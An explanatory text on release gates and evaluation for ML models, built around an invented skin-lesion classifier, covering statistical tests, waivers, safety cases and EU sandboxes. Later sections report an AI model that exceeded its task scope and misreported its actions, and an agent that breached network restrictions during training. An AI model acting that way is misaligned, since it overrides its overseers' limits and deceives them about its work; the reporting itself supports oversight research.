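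Suppose the team requires at least 80% accuracy at every clinic. Two engineers who each tested only their own change would both report a pass, but with the changes combined, accuracy at the smallest clinic falls well below that.

Adversarial training more than triples the share of members that the attack finds, but private training removes nearly all of that increase. A negative number in the membership row is an improvement because it means the attack finds fewer members, while in the first three rows it is a loss.

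Several seeds are necessary because the interaction combines the errors of four averages. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the standard error of the interaction with five seeds is $2\times1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.9 points, so an interaction of −5 is clearly more than chance. If the ruler result has a standard deviation of three points, the standard error is about 2.7, and an interaction of −1 could easily be chance.

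Private training needs a separate gradient for every photograph, and adversarial training adds altered copies of each one. Cresswell warns that combining the two methods greatly increases training time and memory use, and that the privacy calculation has to account for the copies. The team should compute $\epsilon$ for both private recipes and keep it equal. Otherwise, the combination may look better or worse only because it gives patients a different level of privacy.

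The table covers one limit on pixel changes and one value of $\epsilon$, and the two changes to the recipe may interact differently at other values. Adding a third change would double the number of recipes to eight, which means training 40 models at five seeds each. If that takes too much compute, the team can train the full recipe and three versions that each leave out one change. Comparing them shows what each change contributes to the full recipe, but not which pairs interact.

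These averages help the team choose a training recipe, but the clinics will receive a single model file, and a model trained from one seed can be worse than the average. The team should base its release decision on the results of all checks on that file. If someone then trains the model a little further to improve accuracy at the smallest clinic, the team has to run every check again on the new file.

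## Turning many results into a release decision

The team drops both retraining methods and returns to the original version B. It has now run the same checks on B and on version A, which the clinics still use. The team, results and minimums are all invented.

| Check | Minimum | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy at a blur radius of 4 pixels | 80% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
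| Accuracy after pixel attack | 50% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Answers unchanged by a pasted ruler | 90% | 66.0% | 70.0% |

B is better than A on three checks and worse on one, and it falls below one of the minimums. Whether B reaches the clinics depends on how the team combines the results.

### Four rules for the same results

If every property has its own minimum, B fails because only 70% of its answers stay the same when a ruler is pasted in, and the team requires 90%. This rule suits a new product, where stopping the release means nobody uses the model. Here, blocking B would leave the clinics with version A, which does even worse with rulers.

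The team could instead require that no result gets worse than the last version's. B fails this rule too, this time because it is 2.8 points behind on blur. Its ruler result no longer counts against it, because A's was also bad and B only has to match it. Applied literally, this rule would stop almost every model. Even if B were exactly as good as A on 20 properties, chance would put it slightly behind on about ten of them. The team therefore has to allow a small loss. But after ten releases that each lose half a point, the clinics' model would be five points worse, so the team should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

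A weighted score combines all the results into one number. With equal weights, B gets 76.3 and A gets 74.5, so B passes. Most of B's lead comes from the attack and ruler results, because they differ more between the versions than accuracy does. If the team gives blur more than about 54% of the weight and divides the rest equally, A scores higher.

A single number also hides weak spots. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same average, 0.7, as a model that scores 0.7 on all three properties. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, lowers the uneven model to 0.62 but still doesn't show which property is weak. Any such score assumes that a gain in one property makes up for a loss in another, which is reasonable when the team is choosing between two models that both meet every minimum. For AI agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy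 agentic AI*, recommend first setting hard limits on severe failures, then looking for the most useful system within those limits. They also advise against averaging stress-test results with ordinary ones.

People who review the full profile can find solutions that no formula offers. They might send B to the clinics with sharp cameras, leave A at the clinic with the blurry one, and ask all the clinics to photograph lesions without a ruler until the team has fixed the fault. But review takes time, and reviewers may favour the result they hoped for. A practical compromise is to have the pipeline apply the minimums and flag every result that got worse, so that people review only the flagged candidates.

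### How far to trust a percentage

All these rules compare measured values, and a measured value depends partly on which photographs happened to be in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy $\hat p$ is likely to be from the true accuracy $p$ when the test set has $n$ independent photographs:

$$P(|\hat p-p|\ge\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n=5{,}000$ gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/10{,}000}$, or about 1.9 points. With 95% confidence, B's true accuracy therefore lies between 90.1% and 93.9%, and A's between 89.1% and 92.9%. The bound is cautious because it holds for any accuracy. The usual normal approximation gives B a margin of only about 0.75 points. Both calculations assume independent photographs, so ten pictures of the same patient provide less information than ten pictures of different patients.

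Renggli and colleagues built a gate, ease.ml/ci, that uses such intervals. A condition is true if the whole interval meets it, false if none of the interval does, and unknown if the threshold lies inside. The user decides beforehand whether "unknown" means pass or fail. With a minimum of 90%, B passes and A's result is unknown. For a medical classifier, it makes sense to count "unknown" as a failure.

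Since the intervals for A and B overlap, the team might conclude that it cannot tell which is better. But both versions classified the same photographs, and the stored predictions contain more information than the two totals:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 4,400 | 150 |
| **A wrong** | 200 | 250 |

Only the 350 photographs on which exactly one version is right can show which is better. If A and B were equally good, those 350 would split between them like coin tosses. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, measures how unusual the actual split is:

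$$z=\frac{200-150}{\sqrt{200+150}}\approx2.67$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.008, so two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in about 0.8% of such tests. An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from different photographs. It gives $z\approx1.79$ and a p-value of about 0.07, which is inconclusive. The paired data put B's advantage between 0.3 and 1.7 points, with 95% confidence.

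Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. With only two classes, A and B give different answers on exactly those 350 photographs, so a dermatologist could measure the difference in accuracy by labelling only those instead of all 5,000. Renggli and colleagues use this method in ease.ml/ci. If a new model changes at most 10% of the predictions, 2,188 labels are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point, with a reliability of 0.9999.

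A reliable gain in accuracy may still be a poor reason to release B. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 test lesions are suspicious, and that A finds 440 of them and B finds 430. B's advantage comes entirely from benign lesions, and it misses ten more suspicious ones than A does. Only A is right on 30 of the suspicious lesions and only B is right on 20, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. The team can be fairly sure that B is more accurate overall, but not that it misses more suspicious lesions. If the same pattern continued, the team would need nearly 1,000 suspicious lesions to be fairly sure of that too, so it should plan the size of its test set around the rarest group that matters.

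### Twenty checks and one sound model

Suppose the team runs 20 independent checks, and each has a 5% chance of stopping a model that has nothing wrong with it. The chance that at least one of them stops the model is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

Holm's method is one way to correct for this. It works on the p-values of the 20 checks, where a small p-value is evidence of a fault:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
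2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the checks before it count as failures.

If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.004, the limits are 0.0025, 0.00263 and 0.00278, so two checks fail. The method keeps the chance of stopping a sound model at 5% or less, even if the checks are not independent.

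The stricter limits also make real faults easier to miss. A check that catches a certain fault 80% of the time at the 5% limit catches it only about 41% of the time at 0.25%. With a second set of labelled photographs, the team could instead repeat every failed check and stop the model only if it fails the same check again. A sound model then fails a given check 0.25% of the time, and at least one of the 20 checks about 5% of the time, while the pipeline catches the fault 64% of the time. For faults that could seriously harm patients, the team may prefer to skip the correction and investigate the extra false alarms.

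Testing more candidate models makes it more likely that a defective one will pass. If a defective model has a 5% chance of passing a check and the developers submit 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Adding checks does not help a defective model get through, because it has to pass them all.

### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the developers try 32 variants of version A, all with a true accuracy of 91%. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 91.8% on average on 5,000 photographs. The extra 0.8 points come entirely from picking the variant that scored best by chance, and they are nearly as large as the one-point gain that B appears to offer.

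Feedback makes this worse, because each time the developers learn whether a model passed, they learn something about the test set and can adapt the next model to it, even if they never see the photographs.

Renggli and colleagues account for this by counting what the developers could have learned. After $H$ models there are $2^H$ possible sequences of passes and failures, and the developers' next model can depend on any of them. A guarantee that has to hold for all these sequences needs an error probability of $\delta/2^H$ for each, where $\delta$ is the error probability for the whole series. If the developers never learn the results, $\delta/H$ is enough. Applied to the invented team's 5,000 photographs at 95% confidence, the method gives these margins:

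| Use of the test set | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.9 points |
| 32 models, developers do not learn the results | 2.7 points |
| 32 models, developers learn each pass or fail | 5.1 points |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error will usually be smaller. Still, with a margin of 5.1 points, the team could not use this guarantee to show that a new model is one point better.

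The user of ease.ml/ci also sets the number of models, $H$, that the test set must last for, and the system calculates how many labelled examples this requires. It counts each use of the test set and raises an alarm when the set is exhausted. The developers then get the old test set for tuning. To limit what they learn before that, the system can send the results to someone outside the development team. It can also report failures to the developers but retire the test set at the first pass. While the set is in use, every earlier model has failed, so there are only $H$ possible histories instead of $2^H$, and the smaller margin applies.

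Renggli and colleagues tried this on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text, with 5,509 test items. A plain Hoeffding calculation would have required 44,268 items for a tolerance of two points. The available items were enough for the system because successive models differed in at most 10% of their predictions. Under all three conditions tested, the system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, in line with their accuracies on the test set, although the developer would have preferred the eighth.

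Labelling is the main obstacle for the skin-lesion team. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, assuming two seconds per label. A dermatologist who takes a minute per photograph would need 500 hours to label 30,000. The conditions in ease.ml/ci cover only the accuracy of the old and new models and the share of predictions that differ between them, so the team would need separate calculations for attacks, explanations and privacy.

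### Gates from 2026

Several recent designs base release decisions on more than accuracy. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* describes a gate that blocks a heart-disease prediction model if either of two measures of unequal treatment between men and women exceeds 0.05. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model labels as ill. The equalised-odds measure is the larger of the gaps between the sexes in true-positive and false-positive rates. An initial model had a parity difference of 0.31, so the gate would have blocked it. After its developers reweighted the training data, the difference fell to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

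That result comes from a dataset of 303 patients, about 61 of whom were in the validation set. If 20 of them were women, one changed prediction would move the women's rate by five points, which is the whole threshold, and the 95% margin of error on the difference would be more than 25 points. A test on 70,000 records is more convincing, although the models there met the limits without any correction. The paper's results after release are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a parity difference of at most 0.05 in production, but a later passage gives 0.07 and describes it as compliant. The explanations are part of the stored record, but the paper specifies blocking limits before release only for the two fairness measures.

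Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes three gates at every stage from data collection to monitoring: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural duties, and one for energy and water use. The pipeline sends each gate the relevant metrics, the model's identifier and the name of the person responsible. The gate returns a decision of "pass", "block" or "throttle" (restrict use), with the threshold behind it and links to signed evidence. An auditor can therefore find out later which rule stopped a model, although the signature, as with a signed model file, does not make the decision right.

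Catapang describes a plan for evaluating the gate but reports no results. Two reviewers who do not know the gate's decisions would label 150 proposed changes as safe or risky. The researchers would then measure how often the gate blocks safe changes and passes risky ones. This is the right comparison, and research on gates rarely includes it. However, the sample may be too small to show how often the gate passes risky changes, which is the more dangerous error. If 15 of the 150 changes were risky and the gate stopped all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

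Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail tests that a pipeline can run. The law calls for "appropriate levels" of robustness without naming a number, so the team has to declare one and record how it got there:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}}=\max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}}-\delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level the provider claims in its documentation, $\delta$ is the loss it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ comes from a published benchmark or standard. With a claimed accuracy under attack of 60%, a tolerance of five points and a floor of 50%, the threshold is 55%. A separate fairness test measures eight features of the generated text, such as how cautious the advice is, and corrects for the eight comparisons with Holm's method.

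Paul and Nandy compared the tests with a manual audit of two systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing texts. The tests reproduced all 12 of the audit's findings. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures. One finding was that the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks without a new assessment, and the rate of false statements had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. A gate on the model file would have missed the change because the model's weights stayed the same. The new pipeline hashes the documents and requires a reassessment when the hash changes. However, the comparison does not count false alarms, and it cannot reveal problems that both the audit and the tests missed.

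Agents need release gates in stages because some failures appear only when an agent can act. Qi and colleagues propose first replaying known incidents, during which the agent must not break any hard rule. The agent then faces simulations and attacks in an isolated environment, with a limit on catastrophic events, for example 0.1% of runs. Finally, it goes through a shadow deployment, where it cannot change anything, and then a canary deployment that automatically returns to the old version if violations rise. These recommendations come from a literature survey that does not test the gates. Showing with 95% confidence that catastrophic events occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 runs with no such event.

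### Thresholds, tuning to the gate, and waivers

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* describes its fairness limits as pragmatic design choices. A threshold needs a better reason than that, because it determines which harms the team accepts. One way to find a reason is to compare the costs of different errors. The same paper uses a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

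$TP$ is the number of ill people the model flags, $FP$ is the number of healthy people it flags, and $N$ is the number of people tested. The risk threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of illness at which a doctor would consider treatment worthwhile. If $t$ is 10%, the last fraction is one ninth, so missing one ill person counts as much as nine false alarms.

On the invented test set, A finds 440 suspicious lesions with 390 false alarms, and B finds 430 with 330. At $t=10\%$, A's net benefit is 0.0793 and B's is 0.0787, so B is slightly worse despite being more accurate. B would be the better choice only if missing one suspicious lesion were no worse than six unnecessary examinations. A dermatologist can judge that trade-off far more easily than whether the minimum accuracy should be 90% or 91%.

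In the paper's own example, the heart-disease models have a net benefit of 0.412 at a risk threshold of 15%, while treating every patient as ill gives 0.411. The model trained on reweighted data passed both fairness limits, yet at that threshold it was barely more useful than having no model.

Once a threshold is fixed, developers will work towards it, and a model's score can rise without any improvement in the property being checked. The skin-lesion team could add photographs with pasted rulers to the training set until B passes the ruler check. B might then ignore that ruler but still rely on ink marks. The team should keep a few checks that the developers do not know in detail, such as pasting in a different object each time. If the minimum is 88% and the last eight versions all scored between 88.0% and 88.3%, somebody is probably tuning the model to pass the check.

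It is even easier to tune the gate to the model. Catapang warns that organisations may set permissive thresholds so that nothing blocks a release, and recommends independent review and thresholds fixed before anyone sees the results. The formula by Paul and Nandy has a similar weakness, because a provider that claims less in its documentation gets an easier test. If version B scores 55% under attack and its documentation states that figure, the threshold for the next version falls to 50%, and only the floor prevents a further decline.

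Sometimes a team has good reasons to release a model that failed a check. A waiver is a recorded decision to do so. For version B, it might look like this, with invented details:

```
check:        pasted ruler, minimum 90%, result 70%
model:        lesion classifier B, file hash 7c1e...
reason:       version A, now in use, scores 66%
limits:       three clinics with sharp cameras, no rulers in photographs
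approved_by:  senior dermatologist outside the development team
expires:      after 60 days, or when the model file changes
follow_up:    retrain with rulers on benign and suspicious lesions
```

The limits reduce the harm that the failed check predicts, and the expiry date prevents the exception from becoming permanent. Because the waiver names one file, it does not cover the next version. Catapang's evaluation plan similarly requires anyone who changes a threshold after seeing the results to record the time and the justification. A team should also count its waivers. If it waives the ruler check for three versions in a row, its real minimum is no longer 90%, and it should either fix the fault or openly justify a lower minimum.

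### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It had planned to release the model in October for complex tasks with little human supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model went beyond the task without checking back and did not accurately disclose what it had done.

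According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name publicly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. The two results are probably related, since a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when it should stop and ask.

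This model might have passed under a weighted score, because its gains on difficult tasks could have outweighed its losses on safety. OpenAI seems instead to have applied a minimum for each property, or a rule against getting worse, with people making the final choice. The press reports do not give the thresholds, the size of the decline or the number of test runs, so outsiders cannot tell which rule it used or whether the decline was larger than chance would produce. The case does show that a company's internal checks can stop a commercially important release, which the studies of research pipelines have not shown for the checks they describe. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

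### Safety cases before training continues

A release gate cannot prevent harm that a model does during training. On 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to work offline in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools until it had taken further precautions.

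A safety case could put such a condition in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system, including training it, as well as deploying it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope, covering models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

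For a training run in which an agent uses tools, the main claim might be that the agent cannot cause serious harm outside its test environment before somebody stops it. The developers would need evidence about the network barriers, the monitoring and the time needed to shut down the run. In the September incident, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. An alert is of limited use with a delay that long, so the developers would have to shorten it or argue that the agent could do little damage in the meantime.

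A safety case requires developers to explain why their evidence is sufficient, which a gate with a fixed threshold does not. It suits rare and severe harms, for which a team may have no meaningful failure rate to measure. But developers can also argue persuasively for a weak case, so someone without a stake in the training run should review it and have the authority to stop the training. Because the model's abilities change during training, evidence from an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one. The developers would need to renew the case at intervals, or whenever the model gains access to a new tool.

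## Running a combined evaluation in a laboratory

The waiver lets the invented team send version B to three clinics with sharp cameras, as long as no photograph includes a ruler. Before accepting version B, the clinics hire a university laboratory to test it independently. The laboratory writes its own test plan instead of rerunning the team's checks, because the team chose those checks itself and has compared many models on the same test photographs. Everyone agrees to the plan before seeing any results.

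### A test plan for version B

The laboratory, the plan and its numbers are invented:

```
claim:         finds at least 82% of suspicious lesions and wrongly
               flags at most 10% of benign ones
model:         lesion classifier B, file hash 7c1e..., with resizing code
intended use:  single lesions, no rulers, three clinics with sharp
               cameras; a doctor makes the diagnosis
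threat model:  account holders who can submit any photograph and see
               only "benign" or "suspicious"
access:        outputs, gradients and weights, on the clinics' machines
unseen data:   600 suspicious and 1,400 benign lesions of new patients
order:         file checks; old test set; unseen photographs;
               explanations; disturbances; attacks; dermatologist
stop all if:   the hash changes, or the test contacts an outside server
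roles:         team supplies B; laboratory tests; custodian keeps the
               labels; medical director decides
log:           every run, including failed and abandoned ones
report:        every planned test with counts, and what nobody tested
```

The claim comes first because it determines how much data the laboratory needs. It has two parts because a model that flags every photograph finds every suspicious lesion. To allow for chance, the laboratory accepts the first part only if the lower end of the 95% interval reaches 82%. With $\hat p$ as the share of suspicious lesions that B finds, the condition is

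$$\hat p-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{600}}\ge 0.82$$

To pass, B has to find at least 510 of the 600 lesions. If its true rate is 86%, the rate it had on the old test set, it has about a 78% chance of passing. A larger sample of suspicious lesions would make failing by chance less likely, but three clinics would need a long time to collect it.

The laboratory has only a few weeks, so it gets more access than the attackers in the threat model. It can use gradients to search quickly for the most harmful changes, and it then repeats the successful attacks using only B's answers to find out which ones an account holder could carry out. The membership test needs patients' photographs from the training set, so the laboratory works on the clinics' machines instead of taking copies away.

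The unseen photographs show patients who first came to the clinics after the team had trained B. Two dermatologists label the photographs without seeing B's answers, and a custodian keeps the labels from the developers. Suspicious lesions make up 30% of this set but 10% of the old one. The laboratory reports separate error rates for suspicious lesions and other lesions because overall accuracy on this mixture would not predict accuracy in the clinics.

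The file checks come first because a malicious file could compromise the laboratory's computers, and the wrong file would invalidate every later result. Next, the tester runs B on the old test set, where it should again get 4,600 of 5,000 right. If it gets 4,100, the adapter probably has a fault, and the tester can fix it before using the unseen photographs.

The tester generates explanations before running the disturbance tests because the explanations can help her choose what to disturb. If the attribution maps highlight the dark corners that one clinic's lens leaves in each picture, for example, she can brighten the corners and count how many answers change. The report should list this as a follow-up test, since anyone who looks through 200 maps will find something odd. The dermatologist reviews the maps last, without knowing B's scores, so that good scores don't make her more lenient.

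Stopping rules also cover tests that have gone wrong or can no longer succeed. If an attack fails the test without a size limit, the tester halts and repairs it. If B needs 500 right answers out of 1,000 after a pixel attack, the tester can stop at the 501st wrong one. Stopping early because the score looks good lets more weak models pass, since scores fluctuate at the start and the tester could stop at any high point. EU governments have agreed on a recommendation for supervised trials of new products in general, which calls for procedures to suspend or end harmful experiments, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

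One person can hold two roles in a small project, but the developers should not run the tests or keep the labels. The medical director sets the limits in advance, and the laboratory reports whether B met them. The laboratory has no authority to decide whether to release B, because that is a decision about patients.

### What laboratory validation means

Engineers use technology-readiness scales to describe how far a new technology has come from an idea to regular use. On the nine-level scale the EU uses for research funding, Level 4 means validation in a laboratory and Level 5 means validation in a relevant environment.

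A working group of the European Defence Agency described a version for AI in May 2025. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has ten levels, each ending with a review:

| Level | Name | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Study the literature and the mathematics; no data needed |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
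| 2 | Proof of principle | Test in simulated environments; write requirements and ways to verify them |
| 3 | Systems development | Build a documented prototype and connect its parts in the laboratory |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Test with real, representative data in a realistic laboratory set-up |
| 5 | AI capability | Run beside the current system without affecting decisions |
| 6 | Application | Bring the code to product quality; test explanations with their users in mind |
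| 7 | Integration | Connect to existing systems; test data flows and critical scenarios |
| 8 | System ready | Demonstrate the final form under expected conditions; decide on deployment |
| 9 | Monitoring | Track data and performance in use |

Laboratory work appears at Levels 2 to 4, which differ most clearly in the data they require. Public benchmarks or simulated photographs are enough at Level 2. At Level 4, the group requires real data, even if developers can show that their synthetic data have a similar distribution. The laboratory's 2,000 unseen photographs would meet that requirement, but a test using only simulated blur would not.

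Version B will replace part of a working system, so the group's separate rule for such changes applies. Any change to a component in use sends the system back to Level 7 or earlier, where the developers test it on a fixed "golden" dataset, run metamorphic tests such as the rotation test, and check for data errors at several points in the pipeline. Version B would need these tests even after a good laboratory score, because an error in the connection between the clinics' cameras and the classifier appears only once they are connected.

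A field trial also includes people's reactions. The group warns of hidden feedback loops, in which users change their behaviour and so change the data. For example, clinic staff may notice that B flags close-up pictures more often and start taking photographs from further away. Laboratory tests on stored photographs cannot reveal this. Shadow running at Level 5 brings in new photographs from the clinics, but since the doctors don't see B's answers, it cannot show whether they trust B too much or ignore it. Finding that out requires a trial in which some doctors use B with real patients under supervision.

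A readiness level records what kinds of tests a system has gone through, but little about how well it did. The group gives no numerical pass marks, and its account of the levels contains no example of a system that went through all ten. Its demand that developers explain their choice of scenarios is more useful for a test report. They must explain how they divided an endless range of possible inputs into scenarios, why they chose the critical ones, and what could go wrong in those they left out. For version B, the omitted scenarios would include nails, scalps and very young children.

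### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company can test a new product with the authority that regulates it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 and that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea by the early 2020s. The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. The European Parliament and member governments have since postponed the deadline for setting these up by a year, to 2 August 2027 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), and have allowed the European Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox.

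Participation is voluntary. Some companies want only legal guidance, for example on whether their system counts as high-risk. Others also want technical tests, for which the authority needs in-house or outside testers. At the end, the authority issues an Exit Report, which the company can use as evidence in later audits but which is not a certificate. The company remains liable for harm during real-world tests.

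### The Luxembourg Configurator

Technical testing in a sandbox involves several tools and organisations, so somebody has to bring the results together. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology and the University of Luxembourg built free software for this and released it on 10 June 2026. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe the system and the 11 requirements behind it in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. They drew the requirements from the AI Act's rules on sandboxes, talks with authorities and European initiatives, and their own work as testers in a pilot. The last column gives their assessment of how far the first release has got.

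| | The software must | Reason | State of the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let users choose tests and metrics for each case | Systems, sectors and risks differ | Not used in the pilot |
| 2 | Accept results from outside tools | No tool covers every property | Partly used in the pilot |
| 3 | Show each role a suitable view | A lawyer and a tester need different details | Partly used in the pilot |
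| 4 | Have an open-source core | Authorities must be able to inspect it | Not tested by the pilot |
| 5 | Accept plug-ins through a stable interface | One team cannot write tests for all sectors | Not used in the pilot |
| 6 | Run on the company's own machines | Hospitals and banks may not release data | Not used in the pilot |
| 7 | Limit what each role can see and do | Companies and authorities have secrets from each other | Not used in the pilot |
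| 8 | Generate reports for different readers | One set of evidence serves several audiences | Partly used in the pilot |
| 9 | Keep a log that reveals tampering | Authorities must know that results are unaltered | Covers two components |
| 10 | Store all results in one data model | Results from different cases should be comparable | In use; long-term storage depends on the host |
| 11 | Protect the test system from attack | It holds access to models, and confidential evidence | Depends partly on the host |

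An evaluation starts with a questionnaire about the system's risk category, sector, users, the other people it affects and the properties to test. A language model turns the answers into an AI System Card, a standard profile available as a PDF for people and a JSON file for programs. Buscemi and colleagues found that the model sometimes gets the sector wrong, leaves affected groups vague, or writes cards of very different lengths from similar answers. They have not measured how often this happens. Users can and should correct the card by hand, because it guides the choice of tests. If the card listed version B under consumer software, for example, the tester might never see the medical tests.

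The tester then picks tests from a catalogue, which had ten plug-ins when the paper appeared. Five are for language models and cover bias, performance in several languages, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its rules), answers based on retrieved documents, and the safety of agents. The other five cover classification, regression, anomaly detection, data drift and explainability in conventional models. The skin-lesion laboratory could use the classification and explainability plug-ins, but the catalogue has no pixel attack or membership test.

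To add one, the laboratory would have to meet a contract with four conditions:

1. The plug-in implements the functions that the Configurator calls.
2. It translates its results into the shared data model.
3. It supplies a template for its part of the report.
4. Its documentation follows a standard form, with every parameter and the unit, range and formula of every metric.

The contract ensures that a tool fits the system, but a badly designed attack could still meet all four conditions. The project team currently reviews every plug-in itself. It plans to let outsiders add their own, giving a badge to those that pass a published checklist and marking the others as unverified. It has not decided who should confirm that a test addresses a particular article of the law.

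Once the user has chosen the tests and decided who sees which results, the Configurator sets up the test environment. Its execution engine connects to the model, runs the tests with stored settings, and keeps passwords and the model's address separate from other components. The shared data model, which extends an existing industry standard for software metrics, stores each result with its dataset, settings and related legal requirement. A measured error rate and an answer from a governance checklist can therefore fit the same structure. Buscemi and colleagues verified that all ten plug-ins fit the data model without losing information, but a new kind of test might not.

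Developers, lawyers and authorities discuss the same results on the dashboard, using different views. A report generator then combines the card, the list of tests, the charts and the comments. Some sections are mandatory for every audience, so a company cannot limit its public summary to favorable results.

### How the tamper-evident log works

The log relies on hashes, the same file fingerprints that identify version B. For four entries $e_1$ to $e_4$, the database ImmuDB hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

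$$r=H\bigl(H(H(e_1)\,\Vert\,H(e_2))\ \Vert\ H(H(e_3)\,\Vert\,H(e_4))\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two values. If somebody later changes entry $e_3$ from "failed" to "passed", the root changes, so an authority that received the old root on the day of the test can detect the change. If the laboratory holds the only copy of the root, it can rewrite both the entry and the root without being detected. The log protects only what someone has entered, so it cannot be used to detect a test that the tester ran elsewhere and did not report.

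According to the paper, the tool announced in the University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026) has a log that can reveal tampering but not prevent it, and in the first release the log covers only the execution engine and the dashboard. The announcement promises tamper-proof evidence, which is more than the paper claims.

### The pilot on a data-protection assistant

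EUSAIR, an EU project that prepares the new sandboxes, ran the pilot and played the role of the authority. An Italian start-up had built a chatbot that helps companies write a data protection impact assessment, a document EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The chatbot works in English, French and Italian. A product manager and a developer from the start-up took part, along with a tester from the Luxembourg institute and legal experts from EUSAIR.

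The tester used two plug-ins. One was new and measured how well different models completed the assessment in different languages. The other was StrongReject, a published set of prompts that test whether a user can get a language model to give answers it should refuse. StrongReject's attacks come from the user's own requests, so it does not cover instructions hidden in a document that the chatbot reads, although Buscemi and colleagues describe it as a test of prompt injection.

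In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot was more resistant in a second run. The legal experts assessed the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the resulting report to its official Exit Report.

The case shows that testing in a sandbox can lead a company to fix a weakness before release. The paper gives no success rates for either run, so it is unclear how much safer the chatbot became. The developers knew the first results when they wrote the safeguards, and the second run used the same benchmark, so the safeguards may block those attacks but not similar ones. A second set of attacks that the developers had not seen would have tested this. The paper also does not report whether the safeguards made the chatbot refuse ordinary questions, or what the other plug-in found.

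The pilot used the shared data model, the dashboard and the report generator, which needed no changes apart from a report template for each plug-in. The tester ran both plug-ins outside the execution engine and imported the results. Nobody used the questionnaire, and the system recorded no audit log. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the Configurator can combine results from outside tools, but the part that would let an authority verify where those results came from still needs a trial.

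### Who chooses the tests

In the Configurator, the technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the company, and the authority can require a minimum set. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest whenever the company influences the selection, because the company then helps decide what evidence about itself will exist. For example, the skin-lesion team could leave out the pasted-ruler test, truthfully report the results for accuracy, blur and pixel attacks, and still give the impression that B has no serious fault.

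The Configurator is supposed to record the selected tests in the log and print them in the report, so that an authority can see which tests are missing. This works only if the reader knows which tests should have been included. Someone who has never heard of the problem of rulers in skin photographs will not notice that a list of 12 tests has none for it. The software also cannot show which tests the company tried privately before making its selection.

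A stronger arrangement would have the authority or an independent dermatologist set the minimum list of tests, which the company could add to but not cut. The company should still take part, because it knows the system best and may know of weaknesses that outsiders would miss. It also helps if the clinics pay for the work, as they do for version B, when the laboratory depends on repeat business from the companies it tests.

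### Dioptra, PARMA and AI Verify

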